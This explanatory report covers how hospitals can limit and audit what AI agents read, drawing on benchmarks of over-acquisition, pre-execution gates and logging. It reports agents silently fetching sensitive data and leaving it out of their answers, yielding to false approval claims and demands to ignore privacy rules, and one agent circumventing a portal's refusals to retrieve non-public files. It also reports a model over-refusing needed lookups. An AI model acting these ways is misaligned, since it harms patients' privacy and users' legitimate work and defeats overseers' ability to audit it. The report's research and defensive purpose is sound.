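Existing standards cover the credential much better than the limits attached to it. OAuth is a widely used framework for letting a program act for a user. Silverlock describes two extensions that suit agents. Token Exchange, from 2020, lets a program swap a broad credential for a narrower one that also records who is acting for whom. DPoP, from 2023, ties a credential to a key. Its proof covers a request's web address and type but not its contents, so it would not reveal that an agent had changed the patient number.

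Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules cover access to a tool server over the web. According to Silverlock, they do not define which tools or arguments a particular task may use, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce those limits. AAuth, a proposed standard whose ninth draft also appeared in July, comes closer to defining them. It gives each running agent its own identity and provides for tool permissions, auditing and an optional "mission", but it is unfinished.

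The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Maiti, writing in March, found that it had not yet published implementation guidance, and knew of no regulator's guidance on securing autonomous agents in healthcare. HIPAA's Security Rule already applies to such agents in general terms, since it limits access to electronic health information to authorised people "or software programs".

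Health data standards provide some of the terms needed to define a limit. FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, divides a record into types such as medicines, conditions and test results. SMART App Launch, a companion standard, lets an app request permission for particular types and, in its newer version, for categories within them. Both were designed for apps in general. Permission for laboratory results would normally cover a patient's HIV test as well as her blood count, so a hospital that wanted to release only one would have to write that rule itself.

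## Auditing what agents read

The back-scan agent's letter does not show what the agent read. If the agent opened the patient's psychiatric notes and HIV result but mentioned neither, a reviewer who saw only the letter would find nothing wrong. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, argue more generally that healthcare organisations must now govern the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

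To audit what an agent reads, a reviewer needs a record of what entered the agent's context and a standard, set by someone other than the agent, for what it needed. Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each built both, and tested 15 models between them.

### Seven kinds of over-acquisition

Zhang and colleagues' PrivacyPeek test measures over-acquisition, which is when an agent takes in more sensitive information than its task needs, whether or not it reveals that information. The test has 1,182 invented cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, law and retail. Each case gives the agent an opportunity to over-acquire in one of seven ways.

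| What the agent takes in | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | Asked for a patient's glucose and medicines, it also opens a staff roster and learns that a doctor is on medical leave |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | Asked for a glucose level, it opens a file of passwords |
| The same document in another format | 145 | Asked for a loan report in Word, it opens a spreadsheet that reveals an offshore fund |
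| Records from the wrong period | 138 | Asked for today's vital signs, it loads the patient's full history |
| Extra fields | 218 | Asked for two laboratory values, it requests every field in the record |
| A file marked confidential | 163 | Asked to review a case file, it opens the judge's notes |
| Evidence for a sensitive inference | 143 | Asked for a loyalty balance, it retrieves purchases that suggest a pregnancy |

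The researchers fixed each case's permitted scope in advance by writing down the output the user wanted, then the sources, fields, period and file format that a correct answer required. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned these outlines into full instructions and records. Every case then had to pass ten automatic checks, including one that confirmed an agent could finish the task without leaving the scope. The researchers also read each case and removed any pressure or deceptive cues.

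Each agent had the same eight tools and at most six steps. Its database tool accepted either a list of fields, such as "glucose, hba1c", or an asterisk for the whole record. Software then searched all the tools' output for sensitive items outside the scope. Opening a confidential file counted against an agent, but listing it or checking its size did not.

The standing instructions told the agents to use "appropriate tools" and contained no privacy rule, so the main results mostly describe what agents do by default. The cases with confidential files are different because the file's name and description warned the agent before it opened the file.

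### Over-acquisition and task completion

All ten models over-acquired, in 6.8% to 52% of cases. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes, shows how often, when a model over-acquired, its answer disclosed none of the sensitive facts on the researchers' list.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with over-acquisition | Of these, nothing disclosed in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
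| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% | 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 11% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16% | 81% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 18% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 92% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80% | 21% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 28% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | 64% |

A reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed most of each model's over-acquisition. The reviewer could also have inferred over-acquisition where there was none, because in nearly 5% of all cases Claude Sonnet 4's answer disclosed a listed fact although its tools had returned no out-of-scope item.

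Models that completed more tasks also tended to over-acquire more. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is probably partly because agents that give up early read little. When the researchers counted only completed tasks, the over-acquisition rate rose for every model, so refusals and failures had made the agents look more careful than they were.

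The correlation doesn't mean that good work requires over-acquisition. Four models completed about 80% of their tasks, and their over-acquisition rates ranged from 18% to 48%. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate but over-acquired less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The sample is also small, at ten models from four families, and a supplier's training choices could account for much of the pattern.

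A hospital's own rates will probably differ from these. The researchers designed every case around an opportunity to over-acquire, which ordinary tasks may not offer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better.

### Privacy instructions and confidentiality labels

Zhang and colleagues then tested three privacy instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, which over-acquired in 29% of cases without one. Telling the model to think about whether the material contained private information reduced the rate to 23%. Telling it that it was a "privacy-aware assistant" that must never expose personal data reduced it to 21%. Adding a list of protected categories, such as health and financial records, reduced it to 17%.

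The researchers gave this last and strongest instruction to five models. It lowered their over-acquisition rates by 4 to 13 percentage points, but every model's rate stayed above half its original level. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 21% to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 36%.

The instruction's wording may explain part of this modest effect. It barred the agent from exposing sensitive data and required it to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person. Both rules limit what the agent reveals, and none of the three versions required it to request only the fields the task required.

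In 44 cases, the sensitive text included a label such as "CONFIDENTIAL" and a ban on sharing it. Seven of the ten models over-acquired more often in these cases than in the others, disclosed more often under a later question, or both. This is weak evidence that labels backfire, because the tasks were not matched and a single case changes a rate by about 2.3 percentage points. A label inside a document can't prevent over-acquisition, since the text is already in the context when the model processes the label.

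### Patient identifiers that the task did not need

Lee and colleagues studied one kind of information, patient identifiers, in much greater detail. They created records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced names, addresses, social security numbers and other identifiers with traceable fake values that a program could detect if they appeared in an answer.

Each agent had three tools. One returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both without identifiers. The third returned ten kinds of identifier, and its description always stated that it was restricted. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as looking up a record number or confirming a member's insurance, needed them.

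The researchers varied the standing instructions in four steps:

- gather all available information with every tool
- a general description of the assistant's job, with no privacy instruction
- access identifiers only when strictly necessary
- a written institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary rule, that designates the identifier tool as restricted

The user's request also came in seven versions. One was plain. In the others, the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull up the full chart first, or claimed that a revised compliance protocol had approved every tool call.

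The combinations the researchers used came to 22,000 trials across all the patients. Three models ran the full set five times with different phrasings, and two ran it once, for a total of 374,000 trials.

The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers and excludes the trials in which the agent had instructions to gather everything. In a "silent" trial, the agent fetched identifiers but included none in its answer.

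| Model | Trials with unneeded identifier calls | Silent trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Stronger instructions reduced unneeded calls. Under the written policy, the first three models made them in only 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. Between 48% and 93% of those calls left no identifier in the answer, so these violations were still hard to detect from the output.

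The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 made no unneeded calls is true only under the two strictest instructions. The model made such calls in 0.5% of trials without a privacy instruction and in 21% when told to gather everything.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls under any instruction, but it skipped some that its tasks required. When told to access identifiers only if strictly necessary, it missed 15.4% of the required lookups, or about 308 of 2,000. A clerk who asked it to confirm a patient's insurance might have received no member number. A test that counted only unneeded calls would have given this model a perfect score, so an audit has to count missed lookups too.

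### False claims of approval

The user's wording had a large effect on the three models that made the most unneeded tool calls. After a plain request, they made such calls in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials, whether they had a privacy policy, a privacy instruction or neither. When the user claimed that someone had already approved every tool call, they made them in 43% to 76% of trials.

Under the strictest policy, all remaining silent access occurred when users tried to override the rules. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, most of it followed the false claim of approval. GPT-OSS-120b ignored that claim under this policy, but 38 of its 39 silent accesses followed the demand to ignore privacy constraints.

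The models' written reasoning gives some hints about why they made these calls. Many explanations referred to the user's instructions or a decision to collect everything before answering. In 8% to 30% of the unneeded calls, depending on the model, the model called the tool even though its reasoning included a statement that the tool would return protected information. These percentages are rough because the two models used to classify the reasoning agreed on this category only 54% of the time.

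A hospital can remove much of this weakness by keeping approvals out of the conversation. A manager who approves an exception can record it in a system that the gate checks, and the gate can ignore any approval that appears only in a user's message.

### Did the extra identifiers improve the answers?

Lee and colleagues also compared answers from trials with and without unneeded identifier calls. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 4 for clinical quality without being told whether the agent had fetched identifiers. For the three models, answers from trials without these calls scored an average of 0 to 0.14 points higher, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

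The exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro after a false claim of approval, when answers with identifiers scored 0.86 points higher than those without. A quarter of the latter contained only the text of a tool call and no clinical answer. Excluding these reduced the gap to 0.71 points.

Identifiers were not fetched at random, so the comparison can't show what caused a difference. A second model's scores agreed only fairly well with GPT-5.4's. The main result is unsurprising because the researchers chose tasks that a model could answer without identifiers. That result does not show whether withholding an HIV test or psychiatric notes would be equally harmless.

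### Three gates and the test they applied

The researchers then ran three pre-execution gates on 5,188 identifier calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. The tasks needed 3,832 of these calls but not the other 1,356.

| Who or what judged the call | Unneeded calls allowed | Needed calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.885% (12 calls) | 1.253% (48 calls) |
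| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% (22 calls) |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

As a gate, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused more than 99% of the unneeded calls that it had itself proposed. It had only one decision to make and an explicit rule to follow: block the identifier tool if clinical and laboratory data are enough, and allow it only for jobs such as verifying identity or insurance. The 12 calls it wrongly allowed all came with the demand to ignore privacy constraints, so pressure from a user can still affect a model that reads the user's request when deciding.

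The researchers had used the same test to label the calls as needed or unneeded. The fixed rule read those labels, so it could not make a mistake. The two models also had an advantage that a hospital might not be able to give them. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for settings in which someone supplies the test. In the back-scan case, writing that test is most of the difficulty.

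The experiment also did not test what an agent does after a refusal or how it handles malicious instructions hidden in a document. It covered needed calls under only two of the seven wordings. The researchers recommend the fixed rule where the hospital already knows the type of task. This rule costs less and doesn't send patient information to a second model's supplier.

### What an agent's log should contain

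Lee and colleagues want hospitals' existing logs to record each tool call with its task and purpose of use. PrivacyPeek's log stores the tool's name, the arguments the agent sent and everything the tool returned. A useful log entry for the back-scan agent would combine both sets of details.

| Part of the entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Approval request 4417, lower-spine MRI | Whether a doctor ordered the scan |
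| Purpose of use | Payment | Whether the minimum necessary rule applies |
| Person responsible | The clerk who started the task | Whom to ask about it |
| Agent | Back-scan agent, version 12 | Which software and instructions to correct |
| Information requested | All laboratory results since 2015 | Whether the agent asked for too much |
| Fields returned | Blood count, HIV test | What entered the agent's context |
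| Decision | Allowed under the fever rule | Whether the gate applied the right limit |

The log should record both the request and the fields returned, because they can reveal different faults. If the agent requests two laboratory values and the tool returns the whole record, the hospital has to fix the tool. If the agent requests every field when it needs only two, the hospital can correct the agent's instructions or remove the option to request every field. Zhang and colleagues count only the returned data as over-acquisition, since a broad request that returns nothing sensitive doesn't expose anyone's sensitive data.

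The field names in a log are usually enough for a reviewer, but a name such as "HIV test" is itself sensitive, so access to the log must also be limited. Free text is harder to audit because an entry that lists "physiotherapy note" doesn't show that the note mentions an HIV clinic. A reviewer would have to open the note to find out.

The log should record refusals because an agent may look for another route after being refused. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent was researching medicine spending in Australia. A government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, so the agent found another way in and retrieved non-public files. Officials said that it did not appear to have taken personal data, though their forensic review was still under way when the prime minister disclosed the incident. A run of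 refusals followed by a successful call to a different tool should therefore prompt an immediate check.

Lee and colleagues warn that a block that can't be overridden may encourage people to circumvent it. They recommend an override that requires someone to attest to the need and leaves a log entry. Hospitals would have to check those entries more carefully than Norwegian hospitals checked the reasons their staff gave.

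The log must also cover every way information can enter an agent's context, including lists of documents, search previews and notes from the agent's own memory. Otherwise it will have the same gap the FBI had when nobody counted its filter as a search.

### Reviewing an access that has a stated task

Explanation-based auditing can show that an employee had a connection to a patient, but not whether the employee needed a particular document. Auditors can review an agent's accesses more strictly if its log records the task each access was for.

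In the review, software would first look for a reason for the task, such as a doctor's order for the scan, to establish the connection to the patient. It would then compare the fields the agent received with the template for that task to test whether they were necessary, though this test is only as good as the template.

This would also reduce the amount of work. Suppose the hospital handles 200 requests a day and the agent opens 30 documents for each. Staff would have only 200 tasks to explain, rather than 6,000 accesses. If they couldn't settle 1% of the accesses using the template, they would have 60 to examine, which would take five hours at five minutes each. An earlier access would not justify a later one, because each new task would need its own order.

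A stated task can make review worse if the reviewer checks only that the task is valid. A valid order would then appear to explain all 30 documents the agent read, including psychiatric notes the task didn't require. Reviewers can notice when an employee opens the chart of a patient they have no connection to, but they would miss an agent's excess reading because it is logged under a legitimate task number.

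The hospital's software should also copy the task description from the doctor's order, not from the agent. If the agent can write to the patient's record, the review should ignore the agent's entries. Otherwise, the agent could write the justification for its own access.

Agents also give employees a new way to snoop. A clerk who wants to read her sister-in-law's record could start a back-scan request for the sister-in-law and ask the agent what it found. If no scan had been ordered, the missing order would expose the clerk. If the sister-in-law were waiting for a scan, the request would look like ordinary work, and to catch the clerk the hospital would have to notice the question she asked afterwards.

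### Agents that use clinicians' logins

None of these reviews will work if the log can't distinguish an agent from a person. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's credential to reach a customer database. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list, the log shows a legitimate export by the employee. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The Token Exchange standard already supports credentials that identify both the person and the agent.

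A survey commissioned by Imprivata, which sells access management software to hospitals, suggests that many agents work through clinicians' accounts. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Brinsa reports that, in clinical workflows, 35% of their organisations ran agents under delegated clinical identity, 46% combined this with service accounts, which belong to software, and 16% used service accounts alone.

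"Delegated" here could mean either that an agent uses a doctor's login, as the title of Brinsa's article suggests, or that the agent's credential names both the doctor and the agent. The published figures don't separate the two cases, though only the first leaves the hospital unable to tell whether the doctor or the agent opened a record.

An agent that used a doctor's login would also weaken the older audit methods. The log would mix her reading with that of an agent that opens hundreds of documents a day, so a sudden change in her behaviour would be harder to detect. The working groups that software infers from shared patients would become unreliable, because the agent's reading would connect the doctor to people she has never worked with. If the agent opened a record improperly, the compliance office would question her first.

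The Health Sector Coordinating Council has recommended treating agents as a new category of insider, with their own identities, limited access to records and baselines of normal behaviour, according to Imprivata (2026). An agent that performs one type of task should behave more predictably than a nurse, so unusual behaviour may be easier to detect. But a baseline is a poor test of whether access is necessary, because an agent that has always requested every field in the record will look normal when it does so again.

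### Agents that nobody approved

In the same survey, 72% of respondents said staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% of the organisations already had agents in production and 44% were testing them.

Brinsa cautions that the 72% figure does not mean that 72% of AI deployments lack approval, or that every unapproved tool is an agent. The report ends by promoting Imprivata's products, and its description of the method omits the response rate, the dates and the questionnaire. Imprivata sells access controls and benefits from findings that hospitals lack them, so the figures are better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

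Pennic reports that 86% of respondents nevertheless believed they could fully control what agents do, though only 17% thought their existing systems for managing identities and access were sufficient without changes. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) adds that 37% acknowledged giving agents identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way. Where a chief AI officer led AI strategy, 73% reported unapproved deployments, compared with 54% where a chief information officer did. Imprivata's report suggests that a dedicated AI leader may simply discover more of them.

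An unapproved tool may leave no entry in a hospital's access log. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) identifies the note-taker as an Otter product. It could only listen and send email, so it was much simpler than the agents that hospitals are now testing. Because it obtained the patients' information from the doctors' conversation without opening a chart, an audit of the record system would have found nothing.

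## What limiting context does to the quality of the work

A hospital that limits what its agent reads still needs the agent to get scans approved. Removing irrelevant text can make a model more accurate, but the model becomes less accurate if it loses text the task needs. Most studies measure these two effects together, because any method of shortening a context tends to remove some useful text along with the irrelevant text. Checking each access also takes time and costs money.

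### The effect of long inputs

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer context hurts performance even when a model can find everything it needs. They took short problems and inserted unrelated essays between the facts and the question. To confirm that the models could still find the facts and question, they had them copy out both word for word.

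Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank spaces as filler, and when they blocked the model from processing the filler.

The paper reports losses of between 13.9% and 85%, but some models lost little or nothing. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on multiple-choice questions and Claude 3.5 lost 68, and Gemini gained six points on arithmetic problems.

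Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to handle long contexts better. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5's score on abstract puzzles fell from 44.2% to 42.0% when the researchers padded its context from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000. A difference that small could be chance. But even the shorter context was long, so one of a few thousand tokens might still have produced better answers.

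Agents also do worse on longer tasks, but context length may not be the main reason. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of their goal and repeated useless steps.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% for agents that kept their normal context and by about half for agents with a compressed context. Adding padding did not make the decline measurably steeper. The paper concludes that long chains of dependent steps cause the decline, and that simply cutting the context is likely to backfire.

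Most agents already cut their context during long tasks. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. To keep going, agents usually summarise their context when it is nearly full or at fixed intervals, whatever it contains. A hospital agent that did this could lose the dates of a patient's physiotherapy and keep her HIV result, even if its task required only the dates. To avoid that, context scoping would have to select information according to what the task needs.

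### Selected passages and whole records

Several studies compare a model that receives selected passages with one that receives as much of the patient's record as fits in its context. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) used 200 real hospital stays for each of three tasks. One task, listing the scans a patient had during a stay, resembles part of the back-scan agent's job.

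The software split the notes into short passages and picked the 60 closest in meaning to a list of scan types, such as "X-ray, CT, MRI". The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of listed scans that were real with the share of real scans that the model listed. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | 60 selected passages (up to 8,000 tokens) | Most recent notes (up to 8,000 tokens) | Most recent notes (up to 128,000 tokens) |
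|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 18 | 66 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 22 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75 | 23 | 77 |

Models given the selected passages scored two to four points lower than with the long context, using at most a sixteenth of the token allowance. They scored far higher than with the same amount of recent text, so the choice of text mattered much more than the amount. On a second task, naming the antibiotics a patient had taken for an infection, all three models did slightly better with 60 passages than with up to 128,000 tokens.

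*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of supplying a patient's history to small open models. The patients averaged about 30 hospital admissions, written up as simulated conversations totalling 35,000 tokens. Every method except supplying the full history was limited to 7,000 tokens. Some of the 1,000 questions had a false premise, which the model was supposed to reject.

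The averages below leave out one of the four models, Mistral 7B, which gave a valid answer to only 179 questions when it received the full history.

| What the model received | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, as far as it fitted | 57% | 14% |
| Most recent admissions | 40% | 21% |
| Selected passages | 60% | 22% |
| Selected facts that another model had extracted | 48% | 24% |
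| Selected passages and facts | 62% | 25% |

The advantage of selection over the full history is smaller than it looks, because one of the three models, Qwen3 8B, often didn't receive the full history. It could hold only 32,000 tokens, so it received truncated versions of many histories, and it gained nine points when given passages and facts instead. The other two models could hold every history in full and gained about two points each, so selection did them little harm and may have helped slightly.

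The extracted facts produced worse results than the original passages, probably because the extraction kept at most ten facts per admission. A hospital that replaces free text with summaries to protect privacy should expect some loss of quality.

*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) shows that selecting context better could improve answers. On questions that draw on several of a patient's notes, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 76% for correctness when given all the notes and 82% when given only those labelled as containing the answer. The labels came with the questions, but in practice nobody has such labels before the work starts.

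The other notes also helped. QwQ scored 27% when it received only the notes without the label, compared with 3% when it received none. Because records repeat information, withholding a note can have less effect than expected, whether or not the task seems to need it.

These comparisons support selecting notes by relevance, but they don't test selecting them by sensitivity, because the search software could draw on any note in the file. A hospital that bars psychiatric notes removes all of them from the search, including the few needed for a task. The gain in accuracy also comes mainly from leaving out large amounts of text, so withholding a one-line HIV result will rarely improve the agent's answer.

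### Tasks that suffer from selection

Selecting passages works best when the question specifies what to look for. A report on an MRI scan contains the word "MRI", so software can find it. Myers and colleagues' third task, identifying the main diagnoses of a hospital stay, used a less specific search query: "What are the patient's diagnoses?" On this task, selected passages did slightly worse than the same amount of recent notes in most comparisons. Every method scored poorly, so the task or the scoring may have hidden larger differences.

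Selecting passages also makes it harder to answer questions about change over time. AlMannaa and colleagues examined 185 questions about patients with long records. On the 41 that involved the order of events or a comparison of visits, the full record gave the better answer 54% of the time and selected passages 37%. For questions about a patient's condition or discharge instructions, selected passages were better 62% of the time and the full record 28%. A language model sorted the questions into types, and 41 is a small number, but the result is plausible because it is hard to tell from a few scattered passages when a change began.

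A date limit works badly when the evidence is old. In Akinrele and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B received only the most recent admissions and answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence was at most two admissions back, but only 36% when it was more than 20 back. When given selected passages and facts instead, it answered 61% of those older questions correctly. A hospital might still choose a date limit because it is easy to enforce and keeps out decades of unrelated history. For the back-scan agent, six months is probably enough for physiotherapy notes and far too short for a history of cancer.

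Suppose a doctor asks an agent why a patient's back hurts. The patient's file contains an 11-year-old letter about her treatment for breast cancer, which can return in the spine. The letter doesn't mention her back, so a search for back pain would probably rank it low, and a fixed list of notes on the back complaint would exclude it. Her insurance request doesn't need the letter if she has finished six weeks of physiotherapy without relief, but the diagnosis might depend on it. The 9/11 Commission similarly objected to need-to-know rules because nobody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

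The doctor might not notice the omission. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, point out that a reader can check an invented statement by following its citation, but a missing fact has no citation. The only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a continuing study raised invented facts as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until asked. Roberts and colleagues expect missing history to matter when a tool recommends diagnoses, summarises a medical problem or drafts a note. They know of no large study that measures the harm.

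*MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organising patient records, adds that a model can produce a coherent answer from a partial record, so readers may not know which parts the model filled in. The three models did something similar with the false-premise questions, rejecting only a quarter of the premises even with the best method in the table above.

An agent can recover from a poor first selection if it is allowed to search again. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems, all using the same open model, on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer treated over many years. The systems' answers were compared with those agreed by oncologists.

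| System | All questions | Simple lookups | Questions that apply criteria across many documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much of the record as fitted | 75.8% | 85% | 56% |
| Repeated search for passages | 75.4% | Not clearly different | 55% |
| Agent with a plan and search tools | 79.6% | 86% | 65% |

The agent's advantage was largest on the hardest questions, which are also the closest to an insurer's criteria. Much of that advantage came from a library of written guidance on how to reason about each type of question. When the researchers removed the library, agreement fell to 76.6%, almost the same as for the other systems. Removing the search filters for document type and date changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. These results are encouraging for context scoping because written guidance about a task can help an agent decide what to look for as well as limit what it opens.

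However, the agent still missed information even though it could search the whole record. Moll and colleagues found 18 answers whose cited sources gave no support, and incomplete retrieval explained 83% of these. They also judged 58% of the agent's errors clinically significant, compared with 19% of the disagreements between doctors.

### Searching for the least a prompt can reveal

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, from October 2025, searches for the most private version of a prompt that still produces a good answer. This directly measures how much sensitive information a model could do without, which the clinical comparisons do not.

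A model first marks the personal details in the prompt, such as names, places, dates and occupations. The software can keep each detail, replace it with something more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. The search then has two stages:

1. It tries deleting and generalising each detail on its own, with everything else unchanged. If the answer fails both times, the search marks that detail as one it must keep.
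2. It starts from the most heavily censored prompt that the first stage allows and tests the answer. If the answer fails, it creates new versions that each restore one detail by one step, from deleted to general or from general to original. It tests the most private version next and stops at the first that passes.

For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was as good as the answer to the original prompt. For medical and legal exam questions, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five. The researchers ran the search for nine models on 533 prompts.

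| Model | Open requests: deleted | Open requests: generalised | Open requests: kept | Exam questions: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Stronger models could generally do the work with less information. This gives a hospital an awkward choice between sending less detail to one of the strongest models, which often run on a supplier's computers, and giving more detail to a small model that can run on the hospital's own.

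The researchers then asked the models to predict, in one attempt and without the search, what they could delete. The models mostly kept too much. They tended to generalise details they could have deleted, even after the instructions explained that deleting a detail protects more than generalising it. On the medical questions, nearly every prediction revealed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5. A model's prediction that it needs an item is therefore poor evidence that it does.

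The search considered only details that identify or describe a person, so the high deletion rates don't show that an agent could do without 86% of a patient's record. An exam question about a fever rarely depends on the patient's name, but deleting the temperature could change the answer. The exam questions were also ones that all nine models had already answered correctly five times, and for the open requests the software put the deleted details back into the answer before GPT-4o judged it.

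The search would be hard to use as a live filter because it compares each new answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the model has to receive everything first. It can also be slow. Ten details with three options each give 59,049 possible prompts, although the search usually stops well before trying them all. To decide which of two versions is more private, the researchers trained a small model that takes 0.31 seconds per comparison, while OpenAI's o1 takes about 8. A search that needs 200 comparisons would therefore take about one minute with the small model and about 27 minutes with o1. A hospital could run the search on invented patients beforehand and use the results to write its templates.

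### Agents without the information they need

Limiting context can also change what an agent does when it gets stuck. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three agent frameworks and six main models on simulated web tasks such as travel bookings and medical intake forms. When the agents lacked information that a task required, they often went to sources the user had not authorised and disclosed what they found there.

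The researchers tried two sets of instructions based on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. One advised agents to avoid sensitive sources they didn't need, and the other stated explicit restrictions.

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with no unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 10.3% |
| Advice | 38.3% | 20.8% |
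| Explicit restrictions | 29.8% | 23.3% |

Both sets of instructions reduced disclosure but did not stop it, and both led to fewer completed tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 41.1% as the completion rate without instructions. The researchers designed the tests to encourage disclosure, so disclosure rates should be lower in ordinary work. When six models had complete materials and an ordinary website, they finished 83.3% of tasks, and none of the failures involved unauthorised disclosure.

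In these tests, the agent could still reach the forbidden sources. A pre-execution gate could have blocked them, but the agent would still have lacked the information. When agents in Cheong and colleagues' study lacked information, some invented an email address and others entered placeholders such as "N/A". The back-scan agent might do the same with the start date of a patient's physiotherapy. A hospital that narrows an agent's access must therefore give it an acceptable way to report missing information, and must also check that the facts in the letter appear in the record.

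### How small refusal rates add up

A gate that rarely makes mistakes can still disrupt many tasks. In Lee and colleagues' test, one model acting as a gate wrongly refused about 1.25% of needed lookups. If a task needs 20 lookups and each independently has that chance of wrongful refusal, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9875²⁰, or about 78%. About 22% of such tasks would therefore lose at least one needed lookup.

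The hospital can let the agent ask a clerk for anything the gate refuses. If the clerk corrects nine out of ten wrongful refusals, the share of lookups that remain wrongly refused falls to 0.125%.

| Needed lookups per task | Tasks that lose at least one | The same, if a clerk corrects nine in ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 47% | 6% |

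Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a template leaves out psychiatric notes, the gate will refuse every such note for the same few patients. In the extreme case, all the wrongful refusals fall on 1.25% of tasks, which lose all their lookups. A lost lookup also does no harm if another document contains the same fact. The 22% is therefore closer to an upper limit on failed requests than to a forecast.

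Reviewing refusals can take much of the clerk's time. A hospital that handles 200 requests a day, each needing 20 lookups, would have about 50 wrongful refusals a day. At two minutes each, the clerk could review those in an hour and 40 minutes. But the agent can't tell which refusals are wrong. If it also asks about one unneeded document per request, the clerk has 250 questions a day, which take more than eight hours to review, and only one in five should be approved.

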